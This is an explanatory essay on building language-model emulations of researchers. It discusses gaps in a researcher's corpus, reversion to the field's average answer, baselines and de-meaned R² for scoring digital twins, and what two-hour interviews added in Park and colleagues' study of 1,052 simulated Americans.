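# Interviewing a researcher before emulating them

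## Emulating a researcher whose writings leave gaps

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text by training on an enormous amount of writing by many different people. It can therefore write in many styles, and a user can tell it to answer as a particular person would. Emulating a researcher means doing this with a scientist or philosopher, for their judgment on research questions. The *original* is the real person, and the *emulation* is a language model prompted or trained to answer and reason as the original would. Emulations are also called digital twins, clones or "sideloads", which mean roughly the same thing.

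*Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a paper about imitating survey respondents, says a twin should answer new questions as the person would. New questions are the hard part, because a search engine can already find what somebody wrote. The paper adds that no set of inputs fully captures a person, so every twin loses something.

Much of the interest in emulating researchers comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Unlike a researcher, a program can run all day without tiring, in as many copies as someone will pay for. If its judgment came close to the researcher's, the field could do more work before powerful AI systems arrive.

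### The basic recipe

By March 2023 a proposal along these lines was online at LessWrong, a discussion forum where many alignment researchers write. *Project "MIRI as a Service"* takes its name from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field. Ideally, its writer would upload the minds of the institute's staff (with their consent), make thousands of copies and speed them up, and this might solve alignment within years or even months. Nobody can upload a mind. So the post offers what it calls a poor man's version:

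1. Collect everything the person has ever written.
2. Take the smartest language model available.
3. Fine-tune it on the writings, that is, continue its training on this one author so that its internal numbers shift towards them.
4. When a better model comes out, do it all again.

A cheaper alternative to fine-tuning is to leave the model unchanged and put the writings into the prompt, the text the model receives along with the question. If the writings are too long, a search program can pick out the passages that seem relevant. The proposal's writer imagined asking the emulation how to get around a set of confinement measures, what could go wrong with a new alignment idea, or how to improve a research roadmap.

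The post suggests starting with a proof of concept that needs only a well-crafted prompt, then fine-tuning a large model on collected writings. The sample prompt tells the model to imagine being the world's top expert in alignment and lists opinions and skills such an expert would have. It doesn't ask the model to play any particular person, so the model answers like a well-informed member of the field, which is useful but isn't an emulation of anyone. One commenter proposed testing emulations against the researchers themselves. Another remarked that the low-tech version of the project is an FAQ, which works because someone answered the questions.

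A later post, *Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asks why nobody has built teams of hundreds of virtual alignment researchers, starting with Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. In the 2025 discussion, the poster described a replica of himself that he runs. He has 8 MB of his own text, which would be about 1.3 million words if it were all in English. That is too much for his model, Google's Gemini 2.5, to process at once, so a script splits the text, passes the pieces to the model and assembles a single answer. He finds the answers surprisingly good at times. The replica criticises his ideas, moderates his research group's chat, prepares data, and helped to design the software it now runs on. He did not expect a similar replica of Yudkowsky to show flashes of genius in 2025, but he thought it could take over a lot of routine alignment work, such as evaluating models.

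He is the only judge of how well his replica does, and others in the discussion were less impressed. One objected that a model imitating a person still makes things up, gets distracted and fails to learn from experience, as language models ordinarily do. Better models weaken that objection. They help much less with the complaint of another commenter, who often asks models to review drafts in the manner of Yudkowsky and finds that the answers lack unusual insight, because a model may reason very well about a question and still have no information about what a particular person thinks of it.

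People who have tried the recipe on themselves disagree on how to carry it out. Turchin (2024), in *Sideloading*, preferred long prompts because companies keep their best models closed to fine-tuning for a year or two and because he could correct a prompt quickly. Gwern (2026), in *Guardian Angels*, thinks that prompting an unchanging model will fail. He is an essayist with an unusually large body of public writing, yet he reports that chatbots imitate him badly. GPT-3 in 2020 seemed to him to understand "Gwern" better than GPT-5.5 Pro did in 2026, although the newer model is far more capable and has had access to millions more words of his. He puts most of the blame on the training that turns a raw language model into a polite assistant. Both men are reporting impressions of their own likenesses, which can't settle the dispute, but Gwern's account is evidence against the idea that more text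 and a stronger model are enough to improve the likeness.

### What a model has to go on

The *corpus* is everything by the original researcher that the emulation can draw on: papers, posts, talks, letters, and interview transcripts. A *silent topic* is one on which the original researcher states no view in the corpus.

Hanna Pelc, an invented researcher, has written at length on interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts inside a neural network compute. Throughout her work, she accepts an explanation of a network only after someone has altered the part in question and seen the predicted effect, and she thinks that findings from small models often don't hold in large ones. She has never written about compute limits, meaning ceilings on the computing power that may go into training one model, or about which experiments deserve funding. She may well have firm opinions on both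 and often share them in conversation.

Suppose a user asks her emulation whether governments should impose a compute limit.

1. The software looks for a statement by Pelc on the subject. There is none. A search by similarity returns the nearest passages whether or not they answer the question, so the model may receive a paragraph in which she grumbles about the cost of an experiment.
2. The model can reason from her views on neighbouring matters, but they point both ways. If small models mislead, researchers need large ones to study, and she would oppose a limit. If small models mislead, then nobody understands the large ones, and she would favour it. Either argument would sound like Pelc.
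3. It can use facts about her, such as her employer, her training and her co-authors. These narrow things down a little, to what people in her position tend to think.
4. The rest has to come from the model's general training, which includes a great deal of what people in AI have written about compute limits. The likely result is the common opinion of her colleagues, in her vocabulary and perhaps with a nod to one of her papers.

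This is *reversion to the average*. When the emulation lacks evidence about the original, it drifts towards the answer that most people in the reference group give. The reference group is the people it makes sense to compare the original with, which for Pelc is her field.

Her papers give more evidence on the funding question, because they show which experiments she chose to run. They leave out the ones she turned down, though, and her choices also depended on grants, students and the machines she could get. An emulation that treats her publication list as a funding policy will probably recommend more interpretability, which anyone could have guessed from her job title alone.

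Turchin saw the same drift even though he had supplied a file of facts about himself that ran to roughly 300,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). His replica came out ruder and more vulgar than he is. He calls this typicality bias, and suspects that the model's expectations about men of his age and nationality overwhelmed the file. On a topic the file doesn't cover, it has no evidence to counter those expectations. He also lists "banalization", in which the replica is a simpler and less sophisticated version of him. In research on simulated survey respondents, the corresponding term is insufficient individuation, which *Who are you?* (2026) explains as a model matching a population but missing the person.

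The average answer is often correct. If four in five of Pelc's colleagues favour a compute limit, there is a fair chance that she does too. But the average answer is wrong on the questions where she disagrees with them, and those questions are the reason to emulate Pelc in particular, since a plain model can already give the field's view.

Gwern gives a reason to hope that the gaps matter less than this. He argues that people's personalities and moral values seem to differ along a small number of dimensions, so a modest amount of the right information might be enough to place someone. If so, a model that had placed Pelc correctly could work out her opinion on compute limits without being told it. The best evidence against this comes from *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which reports 19 studies of digital twins of ordinary people. Each twin was given its original's answers to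 more than 500 earlier questions, but on new outcomes the twins did only marginally better than generic AI personas. Those may have been the wrong questions, but evidently having a lot of information about a person doesn't automatically let a model predict their views on subjects they haven't addressed.

### Three ways of asking

The obvious way to fill the gaps is to ask the researcher. *Elicitation* is any deliberate procedure for getting her to state her views, judgments or reasoning, and three kinds are most common.

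In an interview, a person or a program asks the original open questions, and the transcript is added to the corpus. Asked about compute limits, Pelc might say that she would support one if it exempted models that outside researchers may open up and study. The interviewer can then ask what she would want if no company allowed that. An adaptive follow-up like this, based on what she has just said, brings out conditions she might never have thought to write down. The transcript need not be long. Two hours of talk at 150 words a minute is 18,000 words, little more than 1% of an 8 MB corpus, but it would be the only part that contains her view on compute limits. Outside research gives the idea some support. *Identity from the Outside* (Brunet, 2026) describes how agents built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans matched those people's survey answers better than agents given only demographic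 facts.

A questionnaire has a fixed list of items and usually a fixed set of answers. For example, Pelc might rate from 1 to 7 how strongly she agrees that funders should pay for replications before new methods. Each item takes her seconds, so she can answer dozens on topics her writings don't cover in the time an interviewer spends on two or three. Her colleagues can answer the same items, which shows where her views differ from theirs. But the ratings don't include her reasons, so a 6 gives the model no basis for predicting when she would make an exception or what she would say about a case the item doesn't cover.

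In recorded reasoning aloud, the original says what comes to mind while working on a problem. Pelc, for example, could talk while she ranks three grant proposals. The recording would show what she checks first, which option she drops and why, and where she changes her mind, much of which a finished paper leaves out. Recordings of her ordinary research work could also show this. Turchin did a written version for his own replica, putting down his thoughts without consciously filtering them, though he warns that some self-censorship remains. A commenter on the Yudkowsky post guessed that a thousand pages of Yudkowsky's unedited thoughts might significantly improve a model of him, and added that only he could supply them.

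### Whoever is asked has to be there, and has to have time

All three methods need an original who is alive, reachable and willing. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes an emulation, from early 2026, of a Russian computational scientist who died in 2022. Its builder gathered about 4,000 pages, including 2,000 pages of private messages and 1,300 of scientific publications, and Kiriluk's mother contributed her memories. A close friend found the style, slang and interests accurate. But Kiriluk never kept diaries, and nobody can now ask him about what the pages leave out. His mother gave permission for the project, but the builder could only guess whether Kiriluk would have agreed. Friends can correct the emulation's factual errors, but on topics the pages don't cover, they can only offer their own emulation of him.

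The limit on emulating a living researcher is time. Kiriluk's emulation costs only about $100 a month to run, plus $10 to $20 for pictures. Turchin spent around a month on his own replica, and he estimated that it got 70% of the facts right but captured only 20% of his manner and almost none of his insight. *OpenSideloading* (2025), a practical guide to the method, has the original write down at least 100 core facts, add a timeline and writing samples, and then keep correcting the model's mistakes. The original has to do most of this work personally. An assistant can gather Pelc's papers, for example, but she would have to explain what she thinks about compute limits.

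Interviewing Pelc takes time away from her own research, which is awkward for a scheme meant to multiply researchers' hours. The interview is worthwhile only if the emulation later saves more time than the interview took, so it helps to know what a few hours of questions can reveal.

### Evidence from the public

Most of the evidence on that point is about members of the public. The *Funhouse Mirrors* studies, for example, covered topics such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and the intention to share misinformation. Such results suggest what might happen with researchers, but two differences limit how far they apply.

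Researchers face more technical questions than survey respondents do. Nearly anyone can say how they feel about hiring algorithms, but whether an experiment deserves funding depends on what the method can detect, what others have tried, and a chain of reasoning. A model may make a mistake in that reasoning even if it has an accurate picture of the researcher's outlook. Pelc's answer could also change next month if someone publishes a new result. It's hard to say whether this makes her more or less predictable than a survey respondent, since shared facts also push informed people towards the same answers.

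The other difference is the reference group. For a survey respondent, the average is taken over a country's adults, and a model can already do better if it knows the person's age, education and politics. For Pelc, the average is taken over her field, whose members share much of their training and read the same papers, so an answer can look expert without containing anything specific to her. *MirrorMind* (2025), a system for simulating individual scientists, keeps a scientist's individual memory separate from the discipline's collective memory for a related reason. Its example is the geneticist Barbara McClintock, who discovered "jumping genes" through decades of her own observations, often against the mainstream view. An emulation of her that fell back on her field's opinion could have argued against her discovery. But MirrorMind builds the individual memory largely from publications, so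 on a subject the scientist never wrote about, it still relies mostly on the discipline's memory.

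## How to tell a personal answer from an average one

Suppose Pelc and a large group of her colleagues answer the same 40 yes-or-no questions about AI research, and she agrees with the majority on 30 of them. Someone who has never heard of Pelc could get 75% of her answers right by always giving the majority's answer. If her emulation gets 31 right, its score of 77.5% seems fairly accurate, but it is only one question better than always answering with the majority.

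### Baselines

The *majority baseline* is the score from predicting the reference group's most common answer for everyone. It is high on ordinary survey questions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated the 1,052 Americans who gave two-hour interviews and tested the simulations on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Random guessing got 35% of the answers right, and predicting the sample's most common answer got 59.3%. A language model given each person's demographic details got 60.4%, so those details added about one point over the majority baseline.

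The *no-person baseline* is the score the same model gets when it is given no information about the individual. It shows how much of a good result comes from predicting what people generally say. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* scored random answers at 0.629 and a model with an empty description of the person at 0.734, where 1 is a perfect match. Fourteen demographic facts raised the model's score to 0.746, and the person's full survey answers raised it to 0.748, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance.

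People also don't always repeat their own answers. *Retest consistency* is how often they do when asked again some weeks later, and in Park and colleagues' study it was 79.5% after two weeks. Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by this figure, reasoning that a model can't be expected to predict people better than they predict themselves. That is reasonable, but it raises every score. The demographic simulation reaches 76% of retest consistency, and the majority baseline, which predicts the same answers for everyone, reaches 75%.

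A better measure starts counting at the baseline:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{retest consistency} - \text{baseline}}$$

For the demographic simulation, this gives (60.4 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3), or about 5%. For the interview-based simulation in the same study, which was 69.4% accurate, it gives 50%.

Few studies make this comparison. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for people. Only six both supported such use and compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six reported how well the average answer would have done. One of them was an early version of the Park study, whose current version does report the majority baseline. Ahn and colleagues then rescored four public data sets. For answers on a scale, their baseline was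 the *item mean*, the average human answer to a question, which they calculated without the participant whose answer was being predicted.

| Data set | Language model | Item mean |
|---|---|---|
| The 19 studies of *Funhouse Mirrors* | 75.8 | 76.9 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 72.7 | 75.6 |
| 2016 US election survey | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Social science experiments | 71.4 | 73.3 |

The scores are out of 100, and since the four rows define accuracy differently, only the two figures within a row are comparable. The item mean is the higher figure in every row. The *Funhouse Mirrors* twins were made from the survey answers in Twin-2K-500, which had reported that the twins reached about 88% of retest accuracy. In the rescoring, the twins reach 89.0% and the item mean reaches 92.6%.

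An emulation of Pelc should be compared with the item mean, even though the item mean has the advantage of using other people's answers to the question under test, which the language model never sees. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, tested simulated members of a Dutch survey panel and, as Ahn and colleagues report, left out majority baselines because of this advantage. That makes sense if the simulation is meant to replace a survey that nobody has run. But Pelc's colleagues are available to ask, and if their average answer predicts her answers better than her emulation does, the emulation is no use as a source of her opinions.

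### Why correlation needs care too

Accuracy can understate as well as overstate how much a model has captured about individual people. *Funhouse Mirrors* gives the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics might predict 3 for both, while a model given their full records might predict 3 and 5. Both models are off by one point per person, so their accuracy is identical, but only the second model's predictions show which person feels less in control.

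Correlation distinguishes personal answers from average ones by measuring, for each question, whether people with higher predicted answers also gave higher real ones. Full records raised the average correlation in the 19 studies from 0.145 to 0.197 but barely changed accuracy. That is still a weak correlation, about as strong as the one between height and intelligence.

With a single original, there is no group of people to correlate across, but the emulation's answers can be correlated with Pelc's across questions. Field averages will also correlate with Pelc's ratings, because nearly everybody rates some statements high and others low. When Ahn and colleagues computed correlations this way for participants in the 19 studies, the language model averaged 0.350 and the item means averaged 0.415. The average answer to each question therefore has to be removed before calculating the correlation.

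### Taking an answer apart

Ahn and colleagues do this by splitting an answer into parts. Suppose Pelc rates, from 0 to 100, how strongly she agrees that funders should pay for replications before new methods. Her field's mean is 60, and she answers 85.

1. Her answer is the item mean plus a deviation: 85 = 60 + 25.
2. The deviation is stable signal plus noise. If someone could ask her the question many times without her remembering, her answers might centre on 82. Then 22 points of her deviation are stable and 3 are noise, the part that changes from one occasion to the next.
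3. The stable signal is person signal plus person-by-item signal. Pelc usually answers about 5 points above her colleagues, whatever the question, so 5 of the 22 points are person signal. The other 17 are *person-by-item signal*, the stable part of her answer to this one question that neither the field's average nor her general tendency explains.

All together:

$$85 = 60 + 5 + 17 + 3$$

Her emulation answers 63, which is 22 points below her own answer of 85. It scores 78 out of 100 on the usual accuracy scale, slightly better than the 75 that the field mean of 60 would have scored, but it is only 3 points closer to her answer than the mean is. Somebody who knew that she tends to mark high, but nothing about her views on replication, would have guessed 65 and come closer.

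One question can't show whether an emulation has learned anything about a person, so Ahn and colleagues pool many. They subtract the human item mean from every real answer and from every prediction, which leaves a real deviation $d$ and a predicted deviation $\hat{d}$ for each question and person. For Pelc's question these are 25 and 3. The score, *de-meaned R²*, is the square of the correlation between the two:

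$$R^2_{\text{de-meaned}} = \left[\operatorname{corr}(d, \hat{d})\right]^2$$

The measure runs from 0 to 1. An emulation that always repeats the field mean scores 0, because its predicted deviations are all zero. The measure ignores the overall size of the predicted deviations. If they were always exactly an eighth of Pelc's, the emulation would score 1 even though its answers stayed close to the average, so the ordinary error is worth reporting too. Squaring also removes the sign, so an emulation that reliably got the direction of her disagreements wrong would score well.

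### What the model recovers

Separating signal from noise requires asking the same people the same questions twice. Twin-2K-500 did this about four weeks apart, and Ahn and colleagues analysed 49 of the repeated questions from roughly 2,000 people. The two rounds of deviations correlated at 0.612. If the noise in one round is unrelated to the noise in the other, the two rounds share only the stable signal, so the correlation equals the signal's share of the variance in deviations, which is 61.2%. The other 38.8% is noise, which no predictor can explain, so 61.2% is the highest possible de-meaned R² on these questions.

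Of those 61.2 points, 54.8 are person-by-item signal and only 6.4 are person signal, so most of what makes people differ from the average is specific to the question.

The language model predicts little of this variation. In the 19 studies, de-meaned R² was 0.10% with an empty description of the person, 2.19% with demographics, and 4.44% with full survey records. These gains are real, since the score never exceeded 0.036% when Ahn and colleagues reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study 10,000 times. But 4.44% is far below 61.2%, although the ceiling for these 19 studies is unknown because they asked each question only once. The newer models tested, GPT-5, DeepSeek and two versions of Gemini, scored between 2.19% and 3.44%, all below GPT-4.1, but none of them is a 2026 model.

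On the Twin-2K-500 questions, the model recovered about a third of the person signal and a tenth of the person-by-item signal. People's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the person-by-item signal, and noise in those answers accounts for the shortfall. So the information exists, and asking the person is a good way to get it. The comparison is harsh for an emulation on a silent topic, because it has no earlier answer to look up.

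In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion. They used 12 behavioural studies to test whether twins could replace some of the participants in an experiment. The twins could reproduce average effects but were little help in identifying which individuals differed from the average. The researchers suspected that the twins' records had too little to do with the tasks, so they added a study of how political partisans think the other side sees them, where party membership obviously matters. Richer descriptions improved some of the results in that study but still didn't reliably reduce the number of human answers needed.

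### General facts and particular questions

The model did much better on questions about policy support than on questions outside the policy task. On the ten of the 49 Twin-2K-500 questions that asked how far people supported various policies, the person-by-item signal that the model recovered was 13.4% of the variance in deviations. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, it was 0.4%. People's answers were about equally individual in both sets, with stable person-by-item signal making up 55.7% of the variance on the policy questions and 49.7% on the other set.

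This is probably because the records include each person's party and political ideology, which are relevant to policy but not to most other things. The election survey shows the same unevenness, with the model explaining 21% of the deviations on ideology, 19% on party identification and 0.05% on patriotism.

*Synthetic Personalities* got much better results from a German household panel, possibly also because its test questions were closer to the twins' records. A model with no information about the person scored about 0.65 for accuracy, and one with hundreds of the person's answers reached 0.762. Correlation across people went as high as 0.59, three times the figure in *Funhouse Mirrors*. The test questions were a random fifth of the same pool that supplied the twins' records, so a twin asked about somebody's housing probably had other answers about their housing in its records, whereas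 the 19 studies asked people about new things.

If researchers resemble the public in this, general facts about Pelc will do little to predict her answer to a particular question. Her career, her temperament and her habit of marking high might account for the 5 points. To account for the other 17, the emulation would need something she has said about replication, or about a subject close enough for the model to connect the two. Nobody has measured how a researcher's professional opinions divide into these parts. A coherent research outlook might make Pelc's answers more closely related than a survey respondent's opinions on unrelated subjects, and the views she has already given would then be a better guide to the rest.

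A more important limit here is that the records behind these twins contained only answers to fixed survey questions, and no interviews. Ahn and colleagues leave open whether the records lacked the necessary information or the model failed to use it. Interviewing the original person could supply missing information, but a longer transcript would not help if the model ignored what it already had.

Their own comparison with a simpler method suggests some of both. They fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical technique that predicts an answer from a weighted sum of many facts while keeping the weights small. Using the same records, it scored a de-meaned R² of 9.00% on the 19 studies and 15.35% on Twin-2K-500, where the language model scored 4.44% and 5.28%. So the records contained information that the language model failed to turn into predictions. However, the regression was fitted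 to other participants' records and their answers to each question, while the language model got no such answers. Even so, the regression's 15.35% was only a quarter of the 61.2% ceiling. The rest was either absent from the records or present in some form that a weighted sum can't detect. The regression isn't very practical for Pelc, since it needs many colleagues who have supplied both the records and the answers.

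Fine-tuning, the method in the basic recipe for emulating a researcher, reduced the person-by-item signal that models recovered. In the 19 studies, GPT-4.1's signal fell from 4.31 to 1.71 points after training on participants' earlier answers. On Twin-2K-500, a smaller model's signal fell from 5.67 to 0.52. Yet in the 19 studies the fine-tuned model's answers looked more human, because their spread from person to person rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. The model had learned to disagree with the average about as much as people do, but not who disagrees about what. An emulation of Pelc could likewise become more opinionated and less like her. These models trained on many people's survey answers, so the result may not apply to a model trained on one author's prose, but it is a good reason to check a fine-tuned emulation against the untuned model before trusting it.

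### Asking the researcher's peers

Pelc's baseline is the common answer of her peers, and someone has to measure it, because researchers can be surprisingly bad at guessing it. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) describes a spring 2024 survey that had about 125 alignment researchers rate their agreement with statements on a five-point scale, first for themselves and then for the community. Respondents predicted well which research directions their colleagues found promising. But they wrongly expected the community to believe that human-level AI would arrive within five years, and to regard work on AI capabilities as incompatible with alignment.

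The raw, anonymised answers are public, so they could serve as a baseline. Pelc would rate the same statements, with the five options counting as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. Subtracting the survey's mean from her ratings and from her emulation's predictions gives the two sets of deviations. Strictly, the mean should exclude her own answer if she took part, but with 125 respondents, including it would shift the mean by less than a point.

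The survey may not represent a senior academic's peers, because Berg and colleagues recruited almost entirely through LessWrong and most respondents were under 30. Its age is a bigger problem. If views across the field have changed since 2024, Pelc's current answers will differ from the old mean because everyone's do, and an emulation that reflects the field's current views will seem to capture hers in particular. In Park and colleagues' study, using the most common answers from a public 2022 survey gave a baseline of 56.3%, which is easier to beat than the 59.3% from the participants' own most common answers, though the older survey covered slightly fewer of the questions.

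The choice of peers also matters. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and sorted them into safety researchers, academics and people in industry. If academics averaged 40 on a question and safety researchers averaged 60, an emulation could gain 20 points over the academic baseline just by identifying Pelc's group. The fairest test compares the emulation with the narrowest group large enough to give a steady average.

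Questions also reveal more when Pelc's colleagues disagree about the answer. If nearly all of them agree, a correct answer doesn't show whether the emulation has captured Pelc's own view or only the average one. *Expert Survey* (2025), in which specialists rated areas of research on AI reliability and security, lists the areas where their ratings varied most. The specialists disagreed more about work on putting safety mechanisms in place than about work on evaluating risks, and they often disagreed about how tractable the theoretical foundations are. On questions like these, an emulation can be right about Pelc where the average answer would be wrong.

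No existing survey will cover everything an interviewer wants to ask her, so the interviewer can send the new questions to some of her colleagues as well. Berg and colleagues offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent, and at that rate thirty colleagues would cost $1,200. Without peer answers, the interviewer can ask the model what the field thinks, but it will sometimes be wrong. In the 19 studies, GPT-4.1's average answer to a question was typically about 9 points away from the human average, which is more than Pelc's general tendency to mark high.

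## What a two-hour interview adds

The digital twins that recovered so little about individuals were based only on answers to fixed survey questions. Park and colleagues gave a language model a transcript of each person talking about themselves for two hours, which is closer to what an interviewer might get from Pelc. They compared the results with simulations that used demographic details, survey answers, or a short paragraph the person had written. The questions were about ordinary life, politics and personality, not researchers' professional opinions.

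### The interview

A survey firm recruited the 1,052 participants online in summer 2024, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, called them representative of the US population. The current version of the study more cautiously calls them a nonprobability quota sample, meaning volunteers whom the firm selected to resemble the population. Only 2.3% had not finished high school, against a target of 10.6%, and Democrats were over-represented.

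An AI interviewer called Isabella spoke to each participant, and the participants knew it was an AI. The script came from the American Voices Project, whose interviewers talk to people across the country for about three hours each. Park and colleagues wanted a script written by somebody else so that they couldn't tailor the questions to their own tests, and they shortened it to fit two hours. The interview opens with the participant's life story, for which the script allows ten minutes. Later questions cover family, neighbourhood, work, the police, politics, race, health, religion and money.

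The interviewer works like this:

1. A speech program reads the scripted question aloud.
2. Another program transcribes the reply.
3. A language model, GPT-4o, receives the scripted question as something to find out, along with notes on the person so far and the last 5,000 characters of conversation. It judges whether the person has answered fully.
4. If not, and if the time limit for that question allows, it writes an adaptive follow-up. Otherwise it moves on.

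The interviewer might ask about favourite trails if someone says they grew up in New Hampshire and enjoyed nature there, but moves on to the next scripted question if someone says they are a dentist.

On average, Isabella, the AI interviewer, asked 82 follow-ups in addition to 99 scripted questions, and participants spoke 6,491 words. That is about a third of what two hours of uninterrupted talk would produce, because Isabella spoke 5,400 words and there were pauses. In pilot interviews, simulations predicted survey answers equally well whether the interviewer was the AI or a human.

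Participants then took the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five short experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the whole interview transcript into a prompt and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to predict that person's answers, up to four questions at a time.

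### Where the extra accuracy came from

The scores below are percentages of survey answers that the simulation predicted exactly, and the last column gives retest consistency.

| Questions | Demographics | Interview | Survey answers | Interview and survey | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 60.4 | 69.4 | 69.3 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| Facts and behaviour (35) | 65 | 80 | 76 | 81 | 85 |
| Self-descriptions (18) | 45 | 66 | 62 | 68 | 76 |
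| Political attitudes and votes (67) | 62 | 67 | 69 | 71 | 78 |
| Social and moral attitudes (30) | 61 | 65 | 68 | 69 | 79 |

The simulation based on the self-written paragraph scored 59.7%, barely above the majority baseline of 59.3%. The demographic simulation scored 60.4% and the interview simulation scored 69.4%. Retest consistency was 79.5%, so the interview closed 47% of the gap between the demographic simulation and retest consistency. The interview and survey together closed 65%.

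The survey answers did as well as the interview and took less of the participants' time, with a median of 55 minutes for the whole survey part. But they had an advantage because they came from the same questionnaire as the test. For example, when the model had to predict whether someone thinks sex before marriage is wrong, it had their answer about sex between 14- to 16-year-olds. A questionnaire for Pelc would work this well only on topics close to its own questions.

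The lower rows of the table matter more for emulating a researcher. The interview closed about 75% of the gap on facts and behaviour, 31% on political attitudes, and 22% on social and moral attitudes. The 53 questions about facts and self-descriptions make up a third of the test but produced roughly two thirds of the gain. Pelc's employer and career are already public, and a user wants her opinions from the emulation, so the same interview would probably close less than 47% of the gap for her.

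An interview designed for Pelc needn't have this weakness. The script allotted only about 16 minutes of the two hours to politics and race, and most of the rest to the participant's life and circumstances. An interviewer could spend nearly all of Pelc's two hours on what she thinks. We don't know whether that would bring opinions up to the level of facts.

Some of the gain also reflects how people happened to answer that day. When Park and colleagues scored the same predictions against answers given two weeks later, the interview simulation's score fell from 69.4% to 68.5%, and the combined simulation's from 72.8% to 70.7%. The demographic simulation's score barely changed. By that measure, the interview closes 43% of the gap and the combination closes 54%. These estimates are fairer for an emulation that is supposed to give the researcher's settled views.

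### The 85% figure

Many people know this study for a different number. The 2024 version, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, reported that the interview simulations replicated participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. That figure is still repeated, including in *Conditional Endorsement*, a November 2026 paper that simulates how Canadians would judge their country's AI strategy.

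The 85% figure is accuracy divided by retest consistency, not the share of answers that were correct. Those simulations ran on GPT-4o, an older model. On the 150 questions in the current test, GPT-4o got 65.6% right from the interview, which is 83% of retest consistency. It got 56.2% right from demographics, which is below the majority baseline of always choosing the most common answer. The GPT-4o interview simulations closed about 31% of the gap between the majority baseline and retest consistency. The current ones close 50%, so a better model extracted considerably more from the same transcripts.

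Several of the authors now have a commercial interest in the result. Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein cofounded Simile, which develops AI simulations of human behaviour, and Robb Willer holds equity in it. Jonne Kamphorst cofounded another simulation company, Prior Foundry. The authors state that they designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before either company existed, but they made the revisions afterwards. They publish their code and aggregate results, and academics can apply for the survey responses and the simulated answers. They withhold the interviews for privacy reasons, so outsiders can check the scoring but can't easily rebuild the simulations.

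### A direct test of reversion to the average

A simulation can become more accurate and still give average answers. To test for this, Park and colleagues ran the model for 200 of the participants without giving it any information about them. This generic simulation gave the same answer all 200 times on 83% of the questions. They then checked whether each of the other simulations agreed more with the generic one or with the real person.

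The simulation built from demographics matched the generic simulation 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. The simulation built from the interview and survey together matched the generic one 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. The simulation built from the interview alone was also closer to the person, but only by 4 points.

A simulation could depart from the generic answer at random, so it also matters how often its departures match the person. The combined simulation's departures matched 67% of the time, compared with 62% for the interview simulation and 49% for the demographic one. So the interview made the model's departures both more frequent and more often correct, and an emulation of Pelc needs both on questions where she disagrees with her field.

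The results were less favourable on a harder test, which compared how often each simulation matched the person with how often it matched the model's prediction for anyone of the same age, gender, race, ideology and party. The interview simulation matched the demographic prediction 72% of the time and the person 69%. Noise in people's answers explains part of this, because when people gave the same answer both times, the interview simulation matched the person slightly more often. The combined simulation matched the person more often across all answers, by 73% to 69%. For Pelc, the equivalent of the demographic prediction is what a model expects from an interpretability researcher with her training, and a two-hour interview might not be enough to clearly distinguish her emulation from that.

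### Simulated people are too much alike

The study also checked the simulated sample as a whole against the real one for eight distortions that earlier work had found in simulated respondents.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview | Interview and survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 1 |
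| Distance from the real distribution of answers | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Share of variation along one dimension | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Excess of earnings-maximising choices in games | 0.042 | 0.051 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

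The interview closed a median of 42% of these gaps, and the combination closed a median of 53.5%. The interview roughly halved the shortfall in the spread of answers.

The correlations show a different problem. Even after reading the interviews, the model made attitudes line up with ideology much more closely than they do in real people, who hold mixtures of views that don't fit together neatly. If the same thing happens with researchers, Pelc's emulation would tend to give her all the views that go with her school of thought, including the ones she rejects. An interviewer could reduce the risk by asking her where she disagrees with the people she usually agrees with.

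### Personality, games and training on other people

On the personality questionnaire, the researchers correlated each person's five real trait scores with the five predicted ones. The average correlation rose from 0.73 with demographics to 0.83 with the interview and 0.86 with both, compared with 0.95 when people retook the questionnaire. The demographic correlation is probably high only because many people share the same pattern of high and low traits. Predictions from demographics had a typical error of 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as predicting the sample's average for everyone. The interview reduced the error to 0.57, and the interview and survey together reduced it to 0.47.

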